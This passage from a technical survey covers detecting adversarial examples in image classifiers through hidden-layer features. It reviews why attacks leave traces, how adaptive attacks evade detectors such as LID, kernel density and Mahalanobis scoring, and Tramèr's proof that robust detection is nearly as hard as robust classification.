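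Changing the network's architecture can matter as much as changing the score. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and collect information from all of them in a single summary vector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis detection peaked at 0.50 on this vector, compared with 1.00 on the penultimate layer of a ResNet, although for a different kind of adversarial input from those discussed so far. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested Mahalanobis distance in medical imaging, on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and found that it was less accurate and gave more false positives than a method based on adding random noise to the image. The study used three layers of each convolutional network but only one layer of the transformer, because more would have taken too much computation.

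Detectors that are fitted without adversarial examples have also improved. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents one that looks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. On ImageNet, its combined score had an AUROC of 0.976 against FGSM and 0.9999 against a stronger iterative attack. However, the best of the older detectors still did better against FGSM when they could train on FGSM examples.

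## Why do attacks leave a trace in hidden features, and when is the trace an artefact?

An attacker only has to change the network's answer to fool an image classifier. This doesn't require abnormal hidden features, but detectors often find them. Researchers have offered three explanations for this trace. Attacked images may leave the region that normal data occupy, they may enter another class's region without acquiring that class's typical features, or they may disturb directions in feature space that normal data barely use. More than one of these could be true. Which ones are true affects whether we should expect the trace from attacks in general or only from the attacks, images and networks tested. The experiments below all use non-adaptive attacks, meaning that the attacker didn't try to hide the trace.

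### Off the manifold or into another class

The first explanation, which kernel density detection assumes, is that an attack pushes an image off the manifold of natural images. If so, an attack should lower an image's estimated density more than random noise of the same size does. Feinman and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a lower density than its noisy counterpart 90% of the time for the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 70% for FGSM, a one-step attack.

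This test of the idea is confounded because kernel density compares an image with training examples of the class that the network predicts, and an attack makes that prediction wrong while random noise usually doesn't. If an attack makes the network label a photograph of a cat as a truck, the photograph might still resemble other cats and get a low score only because the detector compares it with trucks.

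The second explanation is that the features move towards the wrong class's examples but stop short of them. Feinman and colleagues describe three places where an attacked image might end up. It may lie far from the wrong class's examples, where kernel density can detect it. It may lie close to both those examples and the boundary between the classes, where dropout uncertainty can help. Or it may lie close to the examples but far from the boundary, which makes detection very difficult.

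*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) explains why the region that a network assigns to a class contains so many atypical images. The researchers sampled images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the confidence passed that level. For a CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. Almost all the images that the network confidently classifies as cats are therefore unlike any photograph of a cat. CLIP gave similar results, even when the caption was a string of random letters.

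A region with so many dimensions comes close to every point. In a simplified model, when the region has only a few dimensions, the expected squared distance to it from a random image is about 500, roughly the squared distance between two random images. This falls to about 50 as the region grows to all 3,072 dimensions. An attacker can therefore move an image into the wrong class long before it looks anything like that class. Across 18 networks, those that were harder to attack had regions of lower dimension, as this account predicts.

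However, Salvatore and colleagues measured dimensions in pixel space, not in hidden features. A network could map a strange image to the same features as a typical cat image, and a detector using those features could not tell the two apart.

### Directions that the classifier hardly uses

Features can leave the manifold while staying close to normal data in Euclidean distance. Suppose normal features lie close to a line, with a standard deviation of 10 along it and 0.1 across it. A normal point 20 along the line from the centre is on average about 20 from other normal points, while a point at the centre but 1 off the line is on average only about 8 from them. Euclidean distance therefore makes the second point look more normal, even though it is ten standard deviations off the line and the first is only two standard deviations along it. Mahalanobis distance accounts for the spread in each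 direction, so it correctly ranks the second point as more abnormal.

According to the third explanation, attacks show up in exactly these narrow directions. The main evidence comes from Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in the data and orders them from the most variation to the least. In these directions, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a simple sum:

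$$d^2=\sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is how far the input lies from the mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of normal data in that direction. The same deviation adds a hundred times as much to the distance in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Since the distance is a sum over directions, we can leave some out and measure how much worse detection gets.

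Kamoi and Kobayashi did this with the 512 penultimate features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a simple classifier on some of the directions, and separately used some of them to tell CIFAR-10 images from the house numbers of SVHN:

| Directions used | Accuracy in classifying CIFAR-10 | AUROC in detecting SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| The first 9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
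| The other 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The classifier needs only nine directions, which makes sense because the means of ten classes can span at most nine dimensions. The other 503 directions are nearly useless for classification but sufficient for detection. The two columns use slightly different directions because, for detection, Kamoi and Kobayashi first subtracted the mean of the nearest class. They also tried a version that ignores classes and measures distance from the overall mean, and there the directions do match. Its AUROC was 0.939 both with all the directions and without the first nine.

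Lee and colleagues derived the Mahalanobis score from the way a softmax classifier computes class probabilities, which suggests that the score measures the classifier's confidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the score works mainly because of information the classifier does not use, which undermines the original argument for the method.

The pattern mostly holds for adversarial examples too. On the same kind of network, with features from several layers, the AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.959 for the original score, 0.958 for the version without classes, and 0.953 when that version also left out the first nine directions. Class information sometimes matters more, as with DeepFool on CIFAR-100, where removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.735.

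If this explanation is right, the trace is a by-product of the attack. The attacker's change to the pixels also shifts the hidden features in directions that have little effect on the network's output, and the attack would work about as well without that shift. Another attack could then fool the network just as well while leaving a much fainter trace.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found signs of the same effect in CLIP. Attacked images had more of their features' energy (squared length) in directions where the features of normal images vary little. However, attacked and normal images also differed strongly along the 20 or so directions with the most variation, so the low-variation directions can't be the whole explanation. The attack also worked by moving CLIP's image features, the same features that the detectors measured.

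### A trace that came from the dataset

Data preparation can also create directions with little variance. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed detecting adversarial examples by applying PCA to the input pixels, because attacked images had unusually large values in the components with the least variance. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and found a substantial difference in the later components but none in the first ones.

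The difference between attacked and normal MNIST images came from the blank border around each digit. Pixels there are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. A typical attack adds a little grey everywhere, including the border, and even a very faint grey is enormous compared with a variance that small. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border.

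This detector used pixels instead of hidden features, but the Mahalanobis score has the same weakness. In a direction where the variance is tiny, dividing by it gives even a small disturbance a large score, whether or not the disturbance has anything to do with fooling the network. To rule this out, a researcher has to find out what the low-variance directions contain or repeat the test on other data.

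Kernel density also worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner suggest that it works on MNIST because it is effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and earlier work had found a nearly identical classifier hard to attack on MNIST. Not every trace is weaker on photographs, however, since dropout uncertainty detected 75% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

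### Stronger attacks and fainter traces

On CIFAR-10, most of Carlini and Wagner's attacked images looked more normal than the originals when measured by kernel density. The attacked images had moved into a part of the wrong class where training examples are dense, which is hard to reconcile with the first two explanations, at least for that attack and network. Feinman and colleagues found the opposite, and one possible reason is that their attack changed the images more. Their Carlini-Wagner examples were an average distance of 2.70 from the originals, compared with 0.169 for Carlini and Wagner's own. This is about 16 times as far if both teams used the same pixel scale.

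The size of the change an attack makes to an image can't fully explain the trace. In Feinman and colleagues' experiments, the basic iterative method lowered the density of 76% of images when it stopped at the class boundary. When it continued well past the boundary, the change was more than four times as large and the density fell for 99% of images. FGSM made an even larger change but lowered the density of only 70%.

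Trained detectors also did worse against better attacks, as Metzen and colleagues' detector network did in Carlini and Wagner's tests. The detector in Li and Li's *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) failed even more clearly. It applies PCA to each convolutional layer, which computes features from small patches of the image, and passes the result to a simple classifier for that layer. It accepts an image only if every classifier accepts it.

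Li and Li reported that a detector trained on one kind of attack also caught a completely different kind, which suggests a general trace. On ImageNet, the detector's first classifier caught 80% of attacks from an older method with no false positives. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector for smaller images, then trained and tested it on their own attack. The first classifier then caught 62% of attacks on MNIST with a 37% false positive rate, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with a 40% false positive rate. False positives accumulate because every layer can reject an image, and the complete detector wrongly flagged 92% of normal MNIST images and 98% of normal CIFAR-10 images. Both the attack and the dataset changed, so the comparison doesn't show which one weakened the trace.

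Carlini and Wagner also tried a general statistical test, maximum mean discrepancy, which checks whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. It found no difference between normal and attacked images in sets of 100 from MNIST, or even in sets of 10,000 from CIFAR-10. They concluded that such tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial examples. But classifiers trained on the same attack recognised about 98% of new MNIST examples, so there was a difference that the test missed. Their broader conclusion, that there are "no known intrinsic properties" separating adversarial examples from normal images, describes what people had found by 2017 and doesn't prove that no such property exists.

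### Confident attacks and attacks made on another network

In the Carlini-Wagner attack, $\kappa$ sets how far the wrong class's score should lead the next-best score. At $\kappa=0$ the network only just misclassifies the input, and at higher values it does so confidently. Ma and colleagues tested local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) only at $\kappa=0$.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, varied this setting. They also tried the elastic-net attack, which extends the Carlini-Wagner attack with a penalty on the total absolute change to the pixels. They trained a separate LID detector for every row and attack in the table below, so each detector had seen the very kind of attack it had to recognise. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

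| $\kappa$ | Carlini-Wagner: AUROC | Carlini-Wagner: share detected | Elastic-net: AUROC | Elastic-net: share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89% | 0.822 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65% | 0.923 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43% | 0.871 | 47% |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40% | 0.829 | 41% |

The near-perfect result holds only in the top left corner. For the elastic-net attack, choosing the candidate with the smallest total absolute change as the final image raised the AUROC at $\kappa=0$ from 0.822 to 0.939.

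Training one detector on examples from all the confidence levels didn't help. Lu and colleagues found that it caught only 45% of Carlini-Wagner examples at $\kappa=0$, half as many as the specialised detector. One plausible reason is that weakly and strongly misclassified images have different LID patterns across the layers, and a logistic regression can't fit both.

Lu and colleagues also made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another. On CIFAR-10, the second network correctly classified 96% of the Carlini-Wagner examples at $\kappa=0$, so very few were successful attacks. Its detector flagged just 1% of the examples, but this isn't a complete failure when so few of them fooled the network.

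The results at $\kappa=40$ are more informative. About 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples fooled the second network, and the published rates imply that its detector flagged around 38% of those, close to the 40% it flagged for attacks made directly on the network. On MNIST, 95% of the examples fooled the second network, and the detector flagged about 35% of those, compared with 49% for direct attacks. Lu and colleagues conclude that LID has limited ability to characterise attacks made on another network. Their figures suggest that high confidence explains most of the loss in detection on CIFAR-10, while the change of network also matters on MNIST.

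### The trace in current vision models

Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, tested Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector on four classifiers for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. One attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps much like the basic iterative method. They tuned one version of the detector on each attack and gave another version no knowledge of the attack. The table shows the AUROCs:

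| Classifier | PGD, tuned | PGD, not tuned | Carlini-Wagner, tuned | Carlini-Wagner, not tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.746 | 0.598 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.999 | 0.829 | 0.553 | 0.547 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.619 | 0.606 | 0.638 | 0.471 |
| ResNet34 | 0.915 | 0.131 | 0.710 | 0.386 |

Against PGD, the untuned detector was nearly perfect on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, and little better than chance on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. On ResNet34, it ranked most attacked images as more normal than clean ones. In 2018, Lee and colleagues reported a score of 0.958 against the Carlini-Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Even with tuning, the detector did not come close to that score against the same attack on any of these four classifiers.

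Another comparison suggests that part of the trace is just noise. Krakover and colleagues included a detector that uses no hidden features and only estimates how noisy an image is. Its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 against FGSM and between 0.87 and 0.97 against PGD, but about 0.50 against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Hidden features may therefore reveal FGSM and PGD largely because those attacks add noise.

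The attacks also left a trace in CLIP, although Krakover and colleagues had made them against the other classifiers. A simple measure of how far CLIP's features had shifted gave an AUROC of 0.939 for FGSM but only about 0.66 for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues attribute the gap to the pattern of the changes, since Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool mostly alter pixels along the edges of objects, whereas the other attacks add something closer to random noise. The size of the changes may also matter, because Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool look for the smallest change that works, and CLIP's features shift more under larger attacks.

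CLIP picks up more than noise. Krakover and colleagues' own detector, which compares an image with ten descriptions such as "An image with corrupted pixels", scored between 0.63 and 0.86 against Carlini-Wagner attacks, where the noise estimate was useless.

The attacker's target can affect detection even when the dataset, the network and the maximum change to each pixel stay the same. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour distance as a detector on TCL, a model that merges image and text features, using captioned photographs from the Flickr30k collection. The AUROC was 0.961 when the attack targeted the image features, which the detector measured, and 0.329 when it targeted the merged features. In the second case, the attacked images tended to lie closer to their neighbours than the normal images did.

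The trace was clearest when the attack added large, noise-like changes or directly moved the features that the detector used. It was often faint when an optimisation attack searched for the smallest change that would fool the classifier, and LID lost much of its accuracy when the attack was also optimised for high confidence. On MNIST, the images' blank borders produced a difference between malicious and normal inputs that disappeared on photographs. Against PGD, changing only the classifier took the untuned Mahalanobis detector from nearly perfect to far worse than chance.

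## Does the separation survive an attacker who knows the detector?

An attacker who knows about the detector has to meet two conditions with a single image: the classifier must give a wrong answer, and the anomaly score must stay below the threshold. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, treat these as constraints to satisfy at once, within a limit on how much the image may change. Let $f$ be the classifier, $s$ the anomaly score, $\tau$ the threshold and $y$ the correct label of image $x$. The attacker needs an altered image $x'$ such that

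$$f(x')\neq y,\qquad s(x')<\tau,\qquad d(x,x')\le\epsilon$$

A non-adaptive attack ignores the middle condition. A detector that catches such attacks may do so only because nobody tried to meet it.

In the earlier two-feature example of Mahalanobis distance, the classes had their means at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, and the detector flagged squared distances above 10. Suppose an attacker alters an image of the first class until its features are $(3.8,1)$. The classifier assigns it to the second class, but its score is 25.04, so the detector flags it. The attacker then alters the image differently, so that its features are $(3.8,0.1)$. The classifier does not use the second feature, so it still assigns the wrong label, but the score drops to $0.2^2/1+0.1^2/0.04=0.29$. This is lower than the 1.25 of the input at $(5,0.1)$, which the detector accepts. These two features no longer distinguish the attack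 from a typical member of the second class.

The example assumes that some small change to the pixels produces the features $(3.8,0.1)$. Whether real networks allow this is a question for experiments.

### Copying another image's hidden features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed directly at the hidden features. They took a source image $x$ and an unrelated guide image $x_g$, and looked for a slightly altered source whose features $\phi$ at a chosen layer were as close as possible to those of the guide:

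$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x_g)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_j|x'_j-x_j|\le\delta$$

The largest change allowed to any pixel value, $\delta$, was usually 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. At that setting the change was barely perceptible, and the guide could not be seen in the altered image.

On CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the search reduced the altered image's distance to the guide at the penultimate layer to about 12% of its original value. The search's objective did not include labels, but in a test with 100 random pairs, the altered image never kept the source's label and took the guide's label 95% of the time.

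The copied features did not look abnormal. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features around each guide and found that the altered images fell among the guide's real neighbours. Images from an older attack, which aimed only for a wrong label, matched such a distribution poorly. An attack can therefore fool the network without producing abnormal features.

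If two images have exactly the same features at a layer, every detector that reads only that layer must give them the same score, whether it uses kernel density, Mahalanobis distance or a trained network. The matches in the experiments were close but not exact, so a trained detector might still be able to tell the images apart by the remaining difference. Sabour and colleagues left that question open.

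A match at one layer does not imply a match at the others. When the researchers reconstructed images from the features of earlier layers, the results looked more like the source. Early layers were also harder to match. At the second convolutional layer, the distance fell only to about 66% of its original value. The method did not always work on handwritten digits and low-resolution images. It sometimes needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. Most of the detector studies used images of these kinds, from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

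### What a detector costs the attacker

Defenders can reply that a detector is useful even if attackers can evade it, as long as evasion requires a more visible change. Carlini and Wagner measured this for the ten detectors they evaded. They compared the average size of the change needed to fool the classifier alone with the size needed to fool classifier and detector together, as a Euclidean distance between the original and altered images:

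| Detector | What it reads | Images | Change that fools the classifier | Change that fools both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | Variation in the output | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Gong and colleagues' classifier | Pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues' network | An early hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

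To evade kernel density on MNIST, an attacker had to make changes 86% larger, which people could begin to notice. The attack's target was demanding, since it sought images with a higher density than the median training image. Kernel density offered no such protection on CIFAR-10, because most of the non-adaptive attack images already scored as more normal than the originals. Metzen and colleagues' detector made the necessary changes on CIFAR-10 34% larger, but the altered photographs still looked identical to the originals.

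Dropout uncertainty was the hardest detector to evade on CIFAR-10. It raised the average change needed roughly fivefold, to 1.1, which was still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. Its score comes from the network's output, so this partial success is weak evidence about detectors that read hidden features directly.

Another way to make an attacker change the image more is to use several detectors, so that the image has to look normal in several ways. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined kernel density, Metzen and colleagues' network and Gong and colleagues' pixel classifier, and flagged an image if any of the three did. On CIFAR-10, the change an attacker needed rose from 0.11 to 0.18. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a photograph, a change of 0.18 moves each number by less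 than one step on the scale of 0 to 255.

He and colleagues suspected that the combination added little because an image that evades one detector often evades the others too. They tested this by attacking each detector separately:

| Attack designed to evade | Also evades the pixel classifier | Also evades Metzen and colleagues' network | Also evades kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel classifier | – | 43% | 96% |
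| Metzen and colleagues' network | 51% | – | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | – |

The explanation fits kernel density well, since it added almost nothing once an attack had evaded either of the other detectors. It fits those two less well, since each caught about half of the attacks designed against the other. The combination still failed because an attacker who knows about all three detectors can search for an image that evades all three at once.

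### When the attacker cannot see the detector

The attacks above used the trained detector, including its parameters, which a defender might keep secret. Carlini and Wagner tested how much this secrecy helps by letting the attacker know the detection method but not access the trained detector.

To test Metzen and colleagues' method, researchers split the training data in half and trained one detector on each half. The attacker knew the classifier and could see one detector, but had to evade the other. On MNIST, 84% of the attacks carried over to the hidden detector. Higher-confidence attacks raised this to 98% but required changes 28% larger. Keeping the detector secret helped even less with kernel density. The defender computed densities from 95% of the training data and the attacker from the remaining 5%, and the attack still succeeded with changes of the same size.

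An attacker who has neither the detector nor the classifier faces a harder task. When Sabour and colleagues tested their altered images on networks other than the one used to make them, those networks misclassified 54% on average, but usually not as the guide's class. This suggests that the copied features did not transfer well, although the images often still caused errors. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) similarly warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that attacks made on a substitute network are often weak unless the substitute closely resembles the target.

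However, the attacker may not need a substitute. Some attacks work by submitting many slightly different images and observing only the final answer. Tramèr and colleagues note that these can do as well as attacks with full access if they run long enough. Secrecy therefore protects a detector better when users cannot send it unlimited queries. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a convincing evaluation should at least let the attacker query the system and know its architecture and training method.

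### Why detectors pass their designers' own tests

Many designers have tested their detectors against adaptive attacks and reported that the attacks failed. But an attack can fail either because no suitable image exists or because the search did not find one. Most attacks use the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to bring the image closer to the attacker's goal. If the gradient is misleading, the search can fail even when a suitable image exists.

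Ma and colleagues tested a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) by modifying the Carlini-Wagner attack to penalise a high LID, and the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues considered this suspicious because the attack could change the image without limit, and such an attack should always be able to succeed. They traced the failure to the nearest neighbours in the LID formula. The gradient is computed from the distances to the image's current neighbours, but other training examples become its neighbours as the image changes, so following the gradient does not reliably lower the LID score.

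Athalye and colleagues got around this by leaving LID out of the attack. They generated adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, changing no pixel by more than 1.5% of its range. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

Lu and colleagues, who also used high-confidence attacks, had still caught about 40% of them on CIFAR-10. They had trained their detectors on the same kind of attack, whereas the detectors in this test were trained on the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack or on FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. That probably accounts for part of the difference, but an attacker can choose an attack the detector wasn't trained on. Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had intended LID for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence.

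By 2020, nearly every newly proposed defence came with an adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, including several detectors, and found a stronger attack against every one using existing techniques. Some designers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had given the attack an objective that was too complicated to optimise well. For one detector, the objective was a sum of four terms whose relative weights had barely been adjusted, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term dominated the rest.

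Another of the thirteen, by Roth and colleagues, adds noise to an image and checks whether the class scores shift more than they would for a normal image. Roth and colleagues tested it against an attack that accounted for the noise and still reported a detection rate of 71% on CIFAR-10. But their attack pushed the classifier's confidence as high as possible, which is abnormal. Tramèr and colleagues instead used Sabour and colleagues' idea and copied the class scores of a normal image from another class. Detection fell to 17%, and to zero when they also made the copied scores stable under noise. They concluded that standard attacks tend to produce images that are either unusually close to a class boundary or classified with unusually high confidence, and that an adaptive attack can avoid both.

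Bryniarski and colleagues identified a more general weakness in attacks on detectors. These attacks must fool the classifier and evade the detector, and they usually optimize a weighted sum of the two goals. The search can then use most of the permitted change to make an image look far more normal than it has to, while the classifier still labels it correctly. The attack they propose instead works at each step on a goal that the image does not yet meet. A second version also tries to avoid undoing progress on the other goal.

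They tested four detectors that nobody had yet broken, two of which read hidden features. Dense-layer analysis trains a second classifier on the activations of the network's fully connected layers. The honeypot method plants weaknesses in the classifier during training, in the hope that attackers will exploit them, and then looks for the activation pattern that these weaknesses produce. The table shows how often an attack produced a wrong class chosen in advance without being flagged, at a 5% false positive rate:

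| Detector | What it reads | Success in the original tests | Success with pixel changes up to 1% | Success with pixel changes up to 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-layer analysis | Hidden activations | At most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Honeypot | Hidden activations | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Outputs of two classifiers | At most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | Pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

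The percentages for the new attacks come from the better of the two versions. Bryniarski and colleagues report an AUROC below 0.5, worse than chance, for all four detectors. The designers of both hidden-feature detectors confirmed that the adversarial images evaded detection. Even if dense-layer analysis had used a threshold strict enough to flag half of all normal images, 87% of the attacks with the larger pixel changes would have succeeded.

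Two similar attacks using the smaller pixel changes had very different success rates against dense-layer analysis, 37% and 83%. A researcher who had tried only the weaker one would have concluded that the detector stopped most attacks.

### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

If a detector fails because it has never seen adaptive attacks, the designer can include them in its training. This is a form of adversarial training, which repeatedly generates new attacks against the current version of a network and trains the network on them. Adversarial training has been one of the more durable ways to make classifiers robust.

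Yin and colleagues applied it to detection by training a separate detector for each class. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to be the only one of the thirteen to survive. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a class, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. In the other, the detectors also classify the image, which is assigned to the class whose detector gives the highest score.

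The designers' own attack on the first version tried to raise the score of every wrong class's detector, although only the detector for the chosen class mattered. Tramèr and colleagues corrected this by attacking one wrong class at a time. At a 5% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% for the first version and from 55% to 37% for the second. More search steps and restarts lowered the figures by only another percentage point, so the remaining robustness was probably real. But adversarial training achieves more than 37% without any detector, which fits Tramèr's later proof that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

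Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, report a much larger improvement. They trained the detector but not the classifier, using one of the adaptive attacks from Bryniarski and colleagues. Before this training, the detectors were perfect against PGD, a standard many-step attack, but their average AUROC on CIFAR-10 against the adaptive attack was only 0.13. Afterwards, it was 0.98. The detectors also worked well when the attacker targeted a classifier that had not been used in their training.

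These results do not establish robustness to the worst attack. Lapid and colleagues ran the tests themselves, using the attack they had used in training and a close relative of it. The attacks also became less successful as the limit on changes to each pixel rose, which is one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. A higher limit should never make attacks less successful, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255 can also change it by less. At the limit of 16, the attacks evaded the CIFAR-10 detectors about 1% of the time on average, while at lower limits the success rate reached 17% for some detectors on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The search therefore missed attacks it could have found, and the figures at the higher limit overstate the protection.

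Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attacker's progress stalled after a few steps. They took this as evidence that the detector had become hard to fool, but progress would also stall if the attacker's search got stuck before finding an input that fooled the detector.

Both methods use detectors that take the image itself as input, so their results do not show that an ordinary classifier's hidden features would hold up after similar training. Adversarially training the classifier could also help hidden-feature detectors by making its features harder to manipulate. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that copying another image's class scores is hard on an adversarially trained classifier. They expect their score-matching attack to fail there, but leave open whether a different attack would succeed.

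### The record so far

Outside researchers bypassed every hidden-feature detector they attacked in these studies. Attacks on kernel density needed more visible changes to MNIST images, but they still succeeded. On CIFAR-10, changes too small to notice defeated Metzen and colleagues' detector, LID, dense-layer analysis and the honeypot method. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on transferring detectors between networks, still describes it as a general finding that adaptive attacks can often bypass detectors that look reliable against non-adaptive ones.

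Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detector, which relies on a vision-language model, on PGD examples alone and found that it still worked well against four other kinds of attack. They also tested it against attacks that took the detector into account. Such tests call for caution when designers run them on their own detectors. LID's designers failed to defeat it with an adaptive attack, but other researchers then succeeded with a simpler one.

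## Is there a mathematical limit on detecting small perturbations?

Tramèr proved a theorem that applies to every detector, whereas a successful attack shows only that one detector has failed. Anyone with a detector that reliably catches images altered by up to a certain amount can use it to build a classifier that labels images correctly under changes half as large. The classifier may be far too slow to run, but it needs no more training data than the detector did. Robust classifiers have been very hard to build, so robust detectors are probably nearly as hard to build.

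### Robust risk with and without rejection

Let $x$ be a normal image with correct label $y$, and let $d$ be a distance between images, such as the largest change to any pixel. A plain classifier $g$ has to label every image. Its robust risk at distance $\epsilon$ is

$$R_\epsilon(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{g(\hat{x})\neq y\}\right]$$

The robust risk is the share of normal images that have at least one mislabelled version within distance $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk.

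Now let $f$ be a classifier combined with a detector, so it can also reject images. Its robust risk with detection, $R^{\mathrm{det}}_\epsilon(f)$, is the worst-case failure rate from the first section. It differs from $R_\epsilon$ only in that rejecting an altered image does not count as a failure.

By the theorem, if $R^{\mathrm{det}}_\epsilon(f)=\beta$, we can construct a plain classifier $g$ with $R_{\epsilon/2}(g)\le\beta$. $g$ is at least as accurate as $f$ on unaltered images.

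### Turning a detector into a classifier

The new classifier $g$ first runs $f$ and returns its label if there is one. If $f$ rejects the image, $g$ searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an image that $f$ accepts, and returns $f$'s label for that image. If there is no such image, $g$ guesses.

Suppose images were points on a line, with a cat at 0 and a truck at 10. The system $f$ accepts and labels points within 1 of either and rejects everything else. It is robust for $\epsilon=8$, because a cat moved by up to 8 cannot reach 9, the nearest point that $f$ labels "truck". If an attacker moves the cat to 4, $f$ rejects it and $g$ searches from 0 to 8. The only accepted points there are between 0 and 1, so $g$ correctly answers "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and finds accepted points with both labels, so $g$ may answer "truck".

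To prove the theorem, take any image $x$ on which $f$ does not fail at distance $\epsilon$, and any altered version $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of it. There are three cases:

- If $f$ accepts $\hat{x}$, its label must be $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and $f$ does not fail there.
- If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$ and the search finds an accepted image $x'$, the triangle inequality gives $d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$. The label of $x'$ must therefore also be $y$.
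- The search cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $f$ accepts it.

So $g$ answers $y$ every time. It can fail only on images where $f$ fails too, which means its robust risk is at most $\beta$.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose we send 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip by choosing the nearest codeword, since two flips could turn 000 into 011, which is closer to 111. In general, a code that detects a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

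### The converse and its cost

A robust classifier can also be turned into a robust detector. Suppose a classifier $g$ has robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. A system $f$ rejects an image if $g$ gives a different label to anything within $\epsilon/2$ of it, and otherwise uses $g$'s label. The robust risk with detection of $f$ at distance $\epsilon$ is then at most $\beta$.

Suppose $g$ is robust on an image $x$ with label $y$, and $f$ accepts an altered version $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Then $g$ gives the same label to every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, including the midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. This midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where $g$ always answers $y$, so $f$ must also label $\hat{x}$ as $y$. Tramèr states this result for any metric, which is slightly too broad. If distance is the number of changed pixels, no image lies halfway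 between two images that differ in one pixel. The midpoint does exist for the usual limits on Euclidean distance or on the size of each pixel's change.

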